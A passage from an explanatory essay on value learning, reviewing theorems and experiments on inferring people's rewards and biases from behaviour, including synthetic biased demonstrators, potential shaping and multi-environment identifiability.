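Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) ran a large test of this kind in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They studied programs meant to describe images with a list of numbers, each tracking one feature such as shape or position, without labels for the features. They first proved that this is impossible without assumptions, because any successful description has alternatives that fit the images equally well but mix all the features together. They stressed that it might still work in practice, since real images could have structure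 that a method can exploit. They then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets with 50 random starts for each setting. The random start and the settings seemed to matter more than the method. Some models turned out well, but the researchers found no way to identify them without labels giving the true features. Similarly, even if a value learner were usually right, its users might be unable to tell when it was right without labels giving the true values.

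### Reading a success and reading a failure

Suppose a learner infers the right dessert for 95 of 100 simulated diners from their choices alone. Theorem 1 still holds, so some assumption must have helped. If every diner had a twin with the same behaviour and the opposite reward, the learner couldn't be expected to score above 50 percent. It scored 95 percent because the experimenter left the twins out. It is sensible to assume that people don't have such twins, but that assumption didn't come from the data. In other experiments the assumption may be less obvious. For example, it may come from the starting point of the search or from settings that the experimenter tuned on diners with known rewards.

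A failure is harder to interpret. If the learner gets only 55 diners right, the cause might be the ambiguity in the theorem, a bad search, too few lunches or a bug. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists only test hypotheses in groups, so they can't tell from a failed prediction alone which hypothesis is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two planets. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory, blamed an unseen planet and found Neptune. They also blamed an unseen planet when Mercury strayed, but that planet didn't exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

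Experiments can rule out some possible causes of a learner's errors. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) wanted to measure how simulated people's biases affect what a learner can infer, without mixing in the effects of a poor search. They used artificial environments with just ten states and 64 candidate reward functions, few enough to apply Bayes' rule exactly. They also varied the length of the observed behaviour from 3 steps to 30. Errors that shrink as the record grows suggest a shortage of data rather than some other problem.

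Wrong answers can also help experimenters work out why the learner failed. If a diner's true planner and reward predict the observed choices better than the learner's answer does, the learner either searched badly or started with assumptions that favored its wrong answer over the true one. If both fit the observed choices equally well but predict different future choices, observing more lunches would help. The error comes from the theorem's ambiguity only if both agree on every choice the diner would ever make.

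### Where the right answers come from

These checks all require the experimenter to know what the diner really wants. Chan and colleagues didn't recruit human subjects because researchers can't choose which biases a person has, and people have a mixture of them, some still undiscovered. They also saw a problem with asking subjects for both behaviour and a reward function, then trying to predict one from the other: "how did we, the experimenters, infer the reward functions from the people?" If the experimenters misunderstand how biases affect what people do or report, they will test against the wrong reward functions, and a learner with the same misunderstanding will be scored as correct. Simulated people avoid this problem, as do experiments that assign people a reward to pursue, but neither reveals what someone wants in ordinary life.

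A common alternative is to treat human judgement as the correct answer. *Position* (2026), a paper on reward models for robots, does so explicitly. Evaluators watched recordings of robots attempting tasks and scored each attempt, with 0 for failure and 100 for success. The paper rates a reward model by how well its rankings agree with the evaluators' scores. This is reasonable for chores, since people can usually see whether a robot has done one, but any mistake the evaluators make is then counted as correct.

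A small study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) shows how hard it can be to tell a mistake from a preference. Eight people rated the behaviour of simulated agents, and they often gave different ratings to attempts that earned similar scores under the environment's built-in reward. The paper takes this as a sign that human ratings capture preferences the built-in reward misses, but inconsistent rating would produce the same pattern. The paper also cites a review by Muslimani and Taylor, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the preference-learning algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 on anyone but the authors.

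Armstrong has argued that developers run into the same difficulty whenever they improve a value learner by hand. His example is a company like Facebook that wants less clickbait in its feeds. Its programmers collect examples, train a network to find similar posts, label the results, retrain, and repeat until the output looks right. They could build a detector for photos of dogs in the same way, but what counts as a dog is fairly objective. Clickbait is roughly what people click on but wouldn't really want to see, so each label is a judgement about someone else's preferences. Even what feels like debugging can put the programmers' own assumptions into the system. If they also label the test set, a score of 98 percent means that the network has learned to agree with their judgements.

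Armstrong considers it perfectly valid for programmers to use their own assumptions, because people's assumptions about one another are very similar. He asks mainly that programmers notice when they are doing it, so that they can watch for cases where users might see things differently and expect the system to need new patches in unfamiliar settings. *Figuring out what Alice wants* goes further, calling value learning "impossible in theory, but doable in practice" because a machine could learn and apply the assumptions that people already use to interpret each other. One commenter objected that these assumptions are just as unidentifiable as the preferences themselves, and that people's judgements of each other can be wrong by standards they later adopt. The reply conceded that extracting the assumptions is no easier than extracting preferences, but held that neither task is insoluble.

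Agreement doesn't make these judgements correct, but using them openly lets other people examine them. Experimenters can report who the judges were and what they were asked, have users rather than programmers do the labelling, and measure how often independent judges agree that a given choice was a mistake. Agreement will probably vary from case to case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, whose subjects disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Where judges disagree like this, an experimenter has to take a side before scoring the learner.

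## Simulated demonstrators whose reward is known

The experimenter writes a simulated diner's reward function, so nobody has to judge what the diner really wants. The experimenter can then show a learner only the diner's behaviour and compare the reward function it infers with the one in the program. Researchers call such a program a synthetic demonstrator. The experimenter also writes the program's biases, so the first task is to express a human bias as a formula.

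### Demonstrators that give in to temptation

Later experiments used two biases from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015). Both are based on hyperbolic discounting, a model of impatience in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where a larger k means a more impatient person. With k = 1 and steps of one day, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the two count as $3.44 and $3.23. This person will choose to wait for the $110, then change their mind when the thirtieth day arrives.

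Alice, who has k = 1, is walking to lunch. A donut is worth 6 to her and a meal at the vegetarian cafe 15. The shortest route to the cafe passes a donut shop after two steps and reaches the cafe after four. When she sets out, the donut counts for 6/3 = 2 and the cafe for 15/5 = 3, so she heads for the cafe. At the door of the donut shop, the donut counts for 6 and the cafe for 15/3 = 5, so she goes in. Evans and colleagues call an agent like Alice naive, because she expects her later self to weigh things as she does now. Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated, which means she foresees that she would change her mind at the shop. She takes a six-step route that avoids it, because the cafe at that distance counts for 15/7, or about 2.1, and the donut counts for 2.

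Evans and colleagues built a learner that inferred an agent's preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise all at once. In one test, an agent ate donuts on two occasions and took the long way round to the cafe on a third. The learner assigned a 59 percent probability to the agent preferring the cafe, while a learner that left out impatience inferred that the agent preferred donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54 percent chose the cafe as the agent's preference. The 59 percent figure depends on the learner's prior, and rises if that prior makes very noisy choices unlikely.

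### Learning the planner from data

That learner had a short list of biases to consider. People surely have biases that nobody has listed, and assuming the wrong one can do harm. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. A machine that attributes this to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so the student can write it again.

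They therefore tried to learn the planner itself from data. Their demonstrators move around grids of 14 by 14 squares, some of them blocked by walls. Seven squares carry a positive or negative reward. At each step a demonstrator can stay where it is or move in one of four directions, and a move sometimes slips sideways. There are six kinds of demonstrator:

- The optimal one plans perfectly.
- The naive and sophisticated ones discount hyperbolically, like Alice and Beth.
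- The myopic one sees only rewards that are a few steps away.
- The overconfident one thinks its moves are more reliable than they are, so it walks close to bad squares.
- The underconfident one makes the opposite error and takes long detours.

Each kind also has a noisy version that follows a Boltzmann policy, for twelve demonstrators in total. The learner received 8,000 policies from each demonstrator, one per grid, and Shah and colleagues averaged their results over ten runs.

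The planner was a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the standard step-by-step calculation of a best policy. It takes in a grid and its rewards and outputs a policy. To match the demonstrator's policies, the learner can adjust the network while holding the rewards fixed, adjust the rewards while holding the network fixed, or adjust both together.

The no-free-lunch theorem applies when the planner and the reward are adjusted together. Shah and colleagues assumed throughout that a demonstrator plans the same way in every grid. They accepted that this is not enough, because sign-reversed pairs of planner and reward still fit every policy. So they tried two further assumptions, one at a time.

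The first is that the learner knows what the demonstrator wants in some of the grids. It receives the true rewards for 7,000 of them, trains the network on those, and infers the rewards in the remaining 1,000. On the podcast AXRP in 2020, Shah called this version "unrealistic in practice" but good for building intuition.

The second assumption is that the demonstrator is close to optimal. The learner is given no true rewards. It simulates 7,000 policies of a perfect planner, trains the network to imitate them, and uses the trained network to make a first guess at the demonstrator's rewards. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together. Nothing keeps the network close to optimal during this last step, so the assumption determines only the starting point.

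### Accurate predictions and useless rewards

Shah and colleagues scored each method in two ways. First, they had a computer plan perfectly with the inferred rewards and recorded the true reward it collected as a percentage of the maximum. This percentage can be negative because some squares carry negative rewards. Second, they moved the walls, left the rewards in place, and counted how often the learned planner and rewards together predicted the demonstrator's next action. The table gives averages of their results.

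| What the learner did about the planner | Reward collected, six demonstrators without noise (%) | Reward collected, six with noise (%) | Actions predicted, all twelve (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed it was optimal | 87 | 47 | 59 |
| Assumed it was Boltzmann-rational | 75 | 85 | 59 |
| Learned it from grids with known rewards | 87 | 92 | 60 |
| Learned it together with the rewards, near-optimal start | 87 | 86 | 61 |
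| The same, without that start | 3 | 3 | 69 |
| Adjusted planner and rewards in turn, near-optimal start | 84 | 86 | 61 |
| The same, without that start | −4 | −4 | 61 |
| Used an exact planner in place of the network | 96 | 48 | 24 |

Over all twelve demonstrators, joint learning collected 86.4 percent of the maximum reward with the near-optimal start and 2.6 percent without it. For the optimal demonstrator, the version without that start inferred useless rewards but correctly predicted 72.4 percent of actions in the altered grids, compared with 63.6 percent for the version with it.

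Joint learning without the near-optimal start scored 2.6 percent because it divided the behaviour wrongly between planner and reward, which is the failure the theorem allows. It had not underfitted, since it predicted all twelve demonstrators better than any other method did, in grids with walls it had never seen.

The rewards inferred in the wrong division seem almost unrelated to the true ones. They weren't simply the true rewards with their signs reversed, because those would have sent a perfect planner to the worst square it could reach, and the score would have been far below zero. A mixture of correct and reversed answers could have averaged near zero, but the ten runs would then have differed far more than they did.

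Oddly, the published result is 2.6 ± 3.7 for all twelve demonstrators. Runs on different demonstrators should not agree to a tenth of a percentage point. Perhaps the inferred rewards led the perfect planner to take the same routes whichever demonstrator supplied the policies, or perhaps there was a mistake in the code. Shah and colleagues don't discuss it. It seems safest to count the twelve results as one. The ± 1.0 they give for the average is about what 120 separate runs would produce, so ± 3.7 is the better guide to the uncertainty.

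The method that adjusts planner and rewards in turn doesn't have this problem, since its scores without the near-optimal start vary from −8.7 to −0.8. It also allows a cleaner comparison, because the versions with and without that start predicted equally well, to within two percentage points for every demonstrator. The version with the near-optimal start collected 85 percent of the reward and the version without it collected −4 percent, so no one could have told from the predictions alone which version to trust.

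Joint learning seems to have detected that some demonstrators were noisy, but to have gained little from whatever it learned about impatience, short-sightedness or overconfidence. Without its last stage, the method with the near-optimal start is the same as assuming an optimal planner. In the table, that stage raised the average reward from 47 to 86 percent for noisy demonstrators, but only from 86.6 to 87.0 percent for those without noise.

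Part of the reason may be that a high score is easy to get. In these grids, a learner that knows the best square can walk there and stay, and a biased demonstrator reveals that square if it eventually reaches it. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is why assuming optimality worked so well on demonstrators without noise. A bias that affects only the route therefore lowers the learner's score very little, and the score hardly measures whether the learner got the other six rewards right.

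### The price of a learned planner

To measure how much reward the learner lost by using the network, Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation of the best policy, smoothed slightly so that the learner could still adjust the rewards through it. With the optimal demonstrator, the learner then collected 98.1 percent of the maximum reward. With the network, it had collected 86.9 percent when some rewards were known and 88.5 percent with the near-optimal start, so the network lowered the score by about 10 to 11 percentage points. The paper's text gives 86.2 percent for the near-optimal start, but that figure is for the version that adjusts planner and rewards in turn, and the paper defines the method as adjusting them jointly.

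They concluded that this loss "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the planner. That fits the results for demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner averaged 96 percent and the best network 87, but not the other results. On the noisy versions of the optimal and overconfident demonstrators, the exact planner collected only 8.7 percent. Over all twelve demonstrators it averaged 72 percent, well below both methods that learned the planner. The network that assumed an optimal planner did about as badly on the same two noisy demonstrators, with 8.5 and 7.0 percent, so the problem was probably ignoring the noise rather than planning exactly. An exact planner with the right noise built in might have beaten every other method, but the paper doesn't report one.

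The exact planner correctly predicted only 25.7 percent of the optimal demonstrator's actions, not much better than guessing among the five available. Several moves are often equally good, which makes high accuracy hard for any method, but this doesn't explain why the exact planner did so much worse than the others. The exact planner still inferred the best rewards for this demonstrator, while the method that predicted its actions most accurately inferred some of the worst.

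### When the learner knows the bias

Chan, Critch and Dragan did away with the network altogether. In the experiment described earlier, with its 64 candidate reward functions and exact use of Bayes' rule, Chan and colleagues wanted to know how much behaviour reveals to a learner that already has the right planner, and how much a wrong one costs. They produced their biases by altering the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of a state to a perfect planner:

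V(s) = max Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)],

where the maximum is over actions a and the sum is over the states s′ that may come next. Each part of the equation offers a different way to go wrong:

- Replacing the maximum with a noisy choice gives Boltzmann-rationality.
- Distorting the probabilities P gives optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control.
- Transforming the reward r can make losses loom larger than gains, which they call prospect bias.
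- Replacing the sum of present and future reward with the larger of the two gives someone who cares mainly about the best moment.
- Lowering the discount factor γ, or cutting off the calculation after a few steps, gives short-sightedness.

A single number sets the strength of each bias. Chan and colleagues ran the demonstrators in 20 randomly generated environments, where three states had unknown rewards with four possible values each. They scored the learner by its log loss, −ln of the probability it ends up giving to the true reward function, so lower is better. A learner that ignores the behaviour and keeps its prior gives each of the 64 candidate reward functions a probability of 1/64, for a log loss of ln 64, or about 4.16.

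Learners that wrongly assumed Boltzmann-rationality sometimes ended up further from the truth than if they had not watched the demonstrator at all. In one of Chan and colleagues' illustrations, a grid has a nearby reward at the bottom and a more distant one at the top. A demonstrator that looks no more than four steps ahead can't see the top reward, so it walks to the bottom. A learner that assumes the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. If the top reward is several times larger, each further walk makes the learner more confident in this wrong conclusion.

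When the learner had the right model of the bias, some biased demonstrators were more informative than perfect ones. In Mara's canteen, for example, suppose a learner knows that she prefers fruit, but not whether fruit is better for her by 1, 2 or 3. If Mara plans perfectly, she takes fruit every day in all three cases, so the learner can't infer the size of the gap however many lunches it observes. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she takes fruit on 73, 88 or 95 percent of days, depending on the gap, and a learner that knows β can work out the gap from how often she takes it. Chan and colleagues prove that, for any number of candidate rewards, there are cases where the Boltzmann-rational policy fully identifies the true one and the perfect planner's policy gives no information about it.

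Non-random mistakes can also reveal a demonstrator's rewards. In another of their grids, a perfect planner goes around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a second, closer reward is worth 1 or 0. A planner that looks only five steps ahead goes to the closer reward when it is worth 1 but not when it is worth 0, so its route shows which value that reward has.

In the random environments, every type of bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the learner did better than with a perfect planner, given 30 steps of behaviour. Optimistic demonstrators were the most informative. The pattern also appeared in a simulated driving task with four candidate reward functions, which differed in how much weight they gave to keeping up speed. Watching a driver that planned three steps ahead removed half of the learner's uncertainty, while one that planned seven steps ahead removed almost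 none. The short-sighted driver left the road to overtake if its reward gave speed enough weight, whereas the other merged between two cars in every case. Chan and colleagues confirmed this with a second method of inference, but they started its search from the true reward weights, so it is weak evidence that a learner could find them.

These results all depend on giving the learner the right type of planner. An approximate version was often good enough, and a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still tended to do better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality. But the learner never had to discover the type of bias, which was the hard part of Shah and colleagues' problem.

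### Later tests

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) reran the 2019 grid experiment with 30 trials instead of ten, using the original code for the older methods. They added a method that trains a network on grids with known rewards to infer rewards directly from a policy, without modelling the planner. It came close to the maximum for all twelve demonstrators and matched or beat the 2019 method that also used known rewards for each one. Much of the earlier shortfall therefore came from fitting a planner and then searching backwards through it, rather than from ambiguity in the behaviour.

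The new method avoids the theorem's limits by using labelled examples. It had 7,000 grids with known rewards, 5,000 for training and 2,000 for checking progress. It also requires demonstrators to behave the same way in training and in use. Schwarzer and colleagues also tested it on simulated robot arms, where some demonstrators consistently reached for the mirror image of the goal. The learner easily corrected for this, because a consistent error can be undone after enough examples. If later demonstrators had reached for the goal itself, the learner would have applied the same correction and sent the robot to the wrong side of the table.

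In one test, the robot had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrators only reached towards the goal and never touched the object. On a scale where 1 means the object is at the goal and 0 means it is no closer than at the start, a robot trained on the inferred rewards averaged 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that assumed the demonstrators were doing the task scored 0 or less.

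The rerun did not include joint learning without the near-optimal start, so it is not evidence for or against the finding that predictions can be accurate even when the learned rewards are useless. That finding still needs a proper replication, especially given the repeated 2.6.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, reversed the problem by giving the learner the reward function and having it infer the bias. Their simulated drivers consider only some of the objects on the road when planning, and a set of weights affects how likely each driver is to notice ice, traffic cones and parked cars. From 125 short drives by each of 1,000 drivers, the learner recovered the weights for ice and cones well and the weight for parked cars less well. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers tend to keep parked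 cars in mind whatever their bias, so the bias seldom shows in their driving. The errors that matter most may therefore be among the hardest to measure from ordinary behaviour.

They also tried to explain a biased driver, who tended to overlook ice, without assuming any bias. They gave ordinary inverse reinforcement learning the true rewards and let it add bonuses for driving on ice, as if the driver liked it, and adjust the noise and the discount factor. Its best imitation was more erratic than the original driver and mostly used one of two icy patches, whereas the original used both about equally. Here, a wrongly attributed preference and a real bias predicted different behaviour. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the learner could add only two kinds of bonus. It might have matched the driver much more closely with a separate reward for every square and move.

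Banerjee and colleagues then moved to a more realistic simulator built on recorded traffic scenes, where 80 drives, or about 12 minutes of driving, were enough to recover a simulated driver's attention weights. They left inferring rewards and biases together, and testing on human drivers, to future work.

### Biases written by the experimenter

Like the chess program discussed earlier, a synthetic demonstrator has its planner and its reward function in separate parts of its program. A learner that recovers the rewards has therefore found a division that the experimenter put there. Experiments in simulated grids, however many are run, cannot show whether human behaviour divides in the same way.

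The learner often interprets the demonstrator's behaviour using the same family of biases that the experimenter used to generate it, as in the experiments by Evans and colleagues, Chan and colleagues, and Banerjee and colleagues. When Chan and colleagues deliberately gave the learner a wrong model, the results got much worse. With real people, the learner's model would be wrong by default, and nobody could measure by how much.

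Shah and colleagues did not give their learner a formula, but they made its task easier in other ways. Each demonstrator had a single systematic bias, sometimes with noise added, and kept it unchanged across 8,000 grids. They admit that this is a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different tasks. Their learner also saw complete policies, including what the demonstrator would do in squares it would never visit. At least half of the 196 squares in each grid were open, so each demonstrator supplied at least 784,000 choices, and nobody has a comparable record of a person making one kind of decision.

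For these reasons, a failure in simulation is often more informative than a success. If joint learning fails with a simple simulated demonstrator and abundant data, there is little reason to expect it to work with Mara. But the failure may be due to the particular network used, as the improvement between 2019 and 2025 suggests.

Studies of real people have the opposite problem, because the true reward is unknown. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 52 people in a street-crossing game and, using public data from an earlier study, 47 people in a driving game. They inferred both the players' rewards and how far ahead the players planned, which could vary from moment to moment. Their method correctly predicted 65 percent of actions in the first game and 72 percent in the second,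 compared with 55 and 63 percent for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. The inferred foresight also correlated with players' own reports of anxiety and impulsiveness, which is some outside evidence that it measures something real about them. The inferred rewards have no similar check, and better predictions don't show that they are correct. In Shah and colleagues' grids, removing the near-optimal start made the inferred rewards worthless even though it improved predictions of the optimal demonstrator by nearly nine percentage points, about as much as Kim and colleagues gained.

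## New environments and interventions that remove some ambiguity

If a learner knows that Mara is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and sees her take fruit on 73 percent of days, it still learns only that the fruit day is worth 1 more to her than the cake day. Many reward functions give this same difference, and some of them imply that she has very different values.

### Potential shaping

The earlier recipe for building such rivals, now called potential shaping, dates from a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. Its usual form reverses the sign of Φ(s), the potential of a state:

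r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

Each action's new reward is its original reward plus the discounted average potential of the states it may lead to, minus the potential of the state in which the person takes it.

Mara's canteen has three states, and the potential Φ is 0 at the counter, −10 for a sluggish afternoon and 6 for an alert one. With a discount factor of one half, the reward for cake changes from 3 to 3 + ½ × (−10) = −2, and the reward for fruit from 2 to 2 + ½ × 6 = 5. The day ends after the afternoon, so the only change to each afternoon's reward is the subtraction of that afternoon's potential.

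| Reward function | Cake | Sluggish afternoon | Fruit | Alert afternoon | Cake day | Fruit day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | −4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rival | −2 | 6 | 5 | −6 | 1 | 2 |

Under the rival reward function, Mara dislikes cake, loves feeling sluggish and hates being alert. Both days keep the same total value because the potentials cancel. The potential of −10 takes 5 off the reward for cake and adds 10 to the reward for the sluggish afternoon. The afternoon counts for half, so this adds back the 5.

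In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out how much freedom this leaves in the maximum-entropy model, a close relative of Boltzmann-rationality in which a person also allows for noise in later choices. They proved that, for any total value assigned to each state, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy. The learner therefore has as many unknown numbers as there are states. Mara's reward function has four numbers, and her choices determine one, which leaves three unknown.

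Skalse and Abate prove that Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy behaviour leave the same ambiguity about the reward. Potential shaping is one kind, and there is a second if the reward can depend on the state an action leads to. For example, suppose cake makes Mara sluggish 80 percent of the time and leaves her alert otherwise. Adding 1 to the reward for cake followed by sluggishness and subtracting 4 from the reward for cake followed by alertness leaves the average reward for cake unchanged, so her behaviour doesn't change either. If cake never leaves her alert, the reward for cake followed by alertness could be anything.

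A perfect planner leaves even more ambiguity, because any reward function with the same best actions fits its behavior. If Mara always takes her favorite dessert, fruit, her choices don't show how much she prefers it to cake, or whether she would prefer cake to a stale bun if the fruit ran out.

### When the leftover ambiguity matters

Skalse and Abate prove that the ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. If Mara fits either of the noisy models, every reward function the learner might infer ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. If she is a perfect planner, those reward functions at least agree with the true one on the best policy.

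That guarantee no longer holds when the learner uses the reward function under other conditions. Suppose a machine plans Mara's lunches and, to protect her from her impatience, gives the afternoon full weight instead of half. Under her true reward function, the cake day is worth 3 − 4 = −1 and the fruit day 2. Under the rival reward function, the cake day is worth −2 + 6 = 4 and the fruit day 5 − 6 = −1, so a machine that had learned the rival would serve her cake.

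Changing the menu can do the same, as in the earlier example of the cake that leaves people alert. Potential shaping matters here because the learner doesn't know Φ, so it can't recalculate the reward for the new cake. If it could, the same Φ would make the cake worth 3 + ½ × 6 = 6 and the whole day worth 3, as under the true reward function.

Skalse and Abate prove that the guarantee fails however small the change in the discount factor or in where actions lead, except in environments where actions make no difference. Suppose a cake leaves people alert just 1 percent of the time. A rival that assigns 103 to cake and −204 to a sluggish afternoon fits everything Mara did in the old canteen. Under this rival, a day with this cake is worth 2.02, just above fruit, when its true value is 1.02. The theorem is less alarming given that this error depends on such large rewards. If the learner could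 assume that all of Mara's rewards lay between −10 and 10, no rival would get this choice wrong.

### Adding a second environment

Observing Mara in both canteens removes most of the ambiguity. Write c, f, s and a for her rewards for cake, fruit, a sluggish afternoon and an alert one. She takes fruit on 73 percent of days in the old canteen and cake on 73 percent of days in the new one, so

old canteen: (c + ½s) − (f + ½a) = −1  
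new canteen: (c + ½a) − (f + ½a) = 1.

The second equation gives c − f = 1, and subtracting it from the first gives s − a = −4. The rival in the table satisfies neither condition.

The learner still can't tell how much Mara likes dessert in general. Adding 10 to the reward for both desserts wouldn't change her behavior, because every day in either canteen includes exactly one dessert. The learner would have to watch her somewhere she could skip it. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for this kind of remaining ambiguity. Two environments fail to identify the reward function if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces the same alternative reward function. Cao and colleagues prove that when only trivial potentials do this, the two environments determine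 the reward function up to a constant.

They illustrated this with a simulated agent that had ten states, five actions and randomly generated rewards. Given only the agent's policy at a discount factor of 0.95, the learner found the wrong rewards, though they reproduced the policy almost exactly. When it also had the policy at a discount factor of 0.25, it recovered the true rewards up to a constant from all six random starting points, apart from small numerical errors.

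The learner in that simulation had the exact policies. With real observations, it matters how different the environments are, as Cao and colleagues point out. Two environments that identify a reward in theory may be useless in practice if they are too similar. After 100 lunches in each canteen, the estimate of s − a would have a standard error of about 0.6. If the new cake still made people sluggish 90 percent of the time, Mara would take fruit on 69 percent of days instead of 73. The learner would have to infer her feelings about whole afternoons from that small difference, and the standard error would rise to about 6.

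### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh's proof that a few well-chosen environments are enough relies on a simple procedure. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the person either stay in one or move to the other. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar search finds the worst. For every other state, the person then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best one otherwise. If the person is indifferent at α = 30 percent, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The experimenter can test all the states at once, so the whole procedure takes roughly 27 rounds to place each of 1,000 states to within 1 percent.

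Nobody can rearrange a person's life this freely, and Amin and Singh call the idea unrealistic. They therefore also studied an experimenter who can only build walls in a maze. In one example, an agent always takes the shortest route to a square x and passes through y on the way. It may care only about x, or it may like y as well. The experimenter can find out which by moving the walls, and can learn how much the agent values x relative to y by making x hard enough to reach.

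They tested this on a simulated agent in a maze of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the best method they tried still misjudged at least one square by more than 5 on average. Their alternative adds mazes one at a time, choosing whichever is guaranteed to rule out the most candidate reward functions. They prove this needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

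### When the planner is unknown

All these methods assume that the learner knows how the person plans. Suppose instead that Mara ignores her afternoons and compares 3 for cake with 2 for fruit, with some noise. She takes cake on 73 percent of days in both canteens. A learner that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational now gets

old canteen: (c + ½s) − (f + ½a) = 1  
new canteen: c − f = 1,

and concludes that s = a, so Mara doesn't mind feeling sluggish. In fact she minds a great deal. With 100 lunches in each canteen, the estimate would be off by about six standard errors. The second environment has replaced an honest ambiguity with a confident mistake.

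A third environment might expose the error. If Mara could choose between a drink that immediately made her sluggish and one that immediately made her alert, she would take the second 98 percent of the time, but the learner expected 50 percent. No reward function fits all three results under the assumed planner. Extra environments can therefore check the assumed planner, though a contradiction doesn't show which planner would be right. They also can't rule out the sign-reversed pair.

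### Choices under uncertainty

Gambles reveal how strongly someone prefers one thing to another, and many everyday decisions are gambles. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts. For example, a doctor who thinks missing an infection is four times as bad as treating a healthy patient should treat anyone whose chance of infection is above 20 percent, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. If every test were conclusive, she would treat exactly the infected patients whatever her priorities, and an observer would learn nothing about them. When tests are inconclusive, the observer can see the level of risk at which she starts treating.

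Laidlaw and Russell prove that preferences are easier to identify when decisions are more uncertain. Uncertainty can even make up for some irrationality. The doctor's priorities may be identifiable even though she doesn't decide optimally, as long as she uses the best rule from a limited family of rules.

The observer still has to know how likely the doctor thinks an infection is. Suppose she considers a missed infection only twice as bad as needless treatment, so she treats when she thinks the risk is above 33 percent, but she mistakes a 20 percent risk for a 33 percent risk. She will treat the same patients as a doctor with the stronger preference and accurate beliefs.

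### A biased user in one world, an unbiased user in another

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this kind of confusion can be permanent. In its model, a user repeatedly picks one of several options, each with a fixed chance of success. The user learns from the outcomes and chooses by Thompson sampling, which means drawing a random guess of each option's chance of success from current beliefs and picking the option with the highest guess. An observer, such as an AI assistant, sees the choices but not the outcomes.

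A biased user misperceives outcomes before learning from them. In the simplest case the bias is fixed. The user perceives a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. An option with success rate μ then appears to have the rate

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

In one of their examples, u is 0.75, v is 0.15, and the four options succeed 20, 50, 60 and 35 percent of the time. To the biased user they seem to succeed 27, 45, 51 and 36 percent of the time. Suppose an unbiased user has options that actually succeed at those rates. Both users start with the same beliefs, perceive successes equally often and update in the same way, so at every step they have the same probability of making each choice, and they can't be told apart from their choices, however many are recorded.

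How much harm this does depends on the bias. Here the 60 percent option still looks best, as the best option always does when u is greater than v. Biechy and colleagues also tested u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, which reverses the ranking. A user with this bias gradually settles on the worst option, but appears to an observer to have tried everything and found a favourite.

They simulated six versions of the problem, running each 20,000 times with 500 choices per run, and trained a classifier to tell biased users from unbiased ones. Its accuracy ranged from 49.5 to 50.3 percent. The theorem guarantees that the two groups make choices with identical probabilities, so a score well away from 50 percent would have meant a bug. The simulations check the code but provide no evidence that people perceive outcomes this way.

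The theorem also depends on the observer not seeing the outcomes. A simulated observer that saw the payoffs learned to tell the two users apart. An assistant that can find out how often its user's choices turn out well is much better placed to tell such users apart than one that has only a list of choices.

### Forcing failures

Confirmation bias varies with what the user already believes. In Biechy and colleagues' model, a user who trusts an option perceives many of its failures as successes, and so comes to trust it more. They prove that such a user has some chance of staying with an inferior option forever. In one simulation, 1,824 of 4,000 biased users got stuck on an option that worked half the time when another worked 80 percent of the time. These users started out expecting the inferior option to succeed 67 percent of the time and the others 25 percent, so the result can't be used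 to estimate how often real people get stuck.

It is still unknown whether an observer could detect this bias from choices alone. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can detect it by interfering, if the user is confident enough in an option. The observer makes that option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user loses confidence in it and switches to another, while a biased user keeps choosing it.

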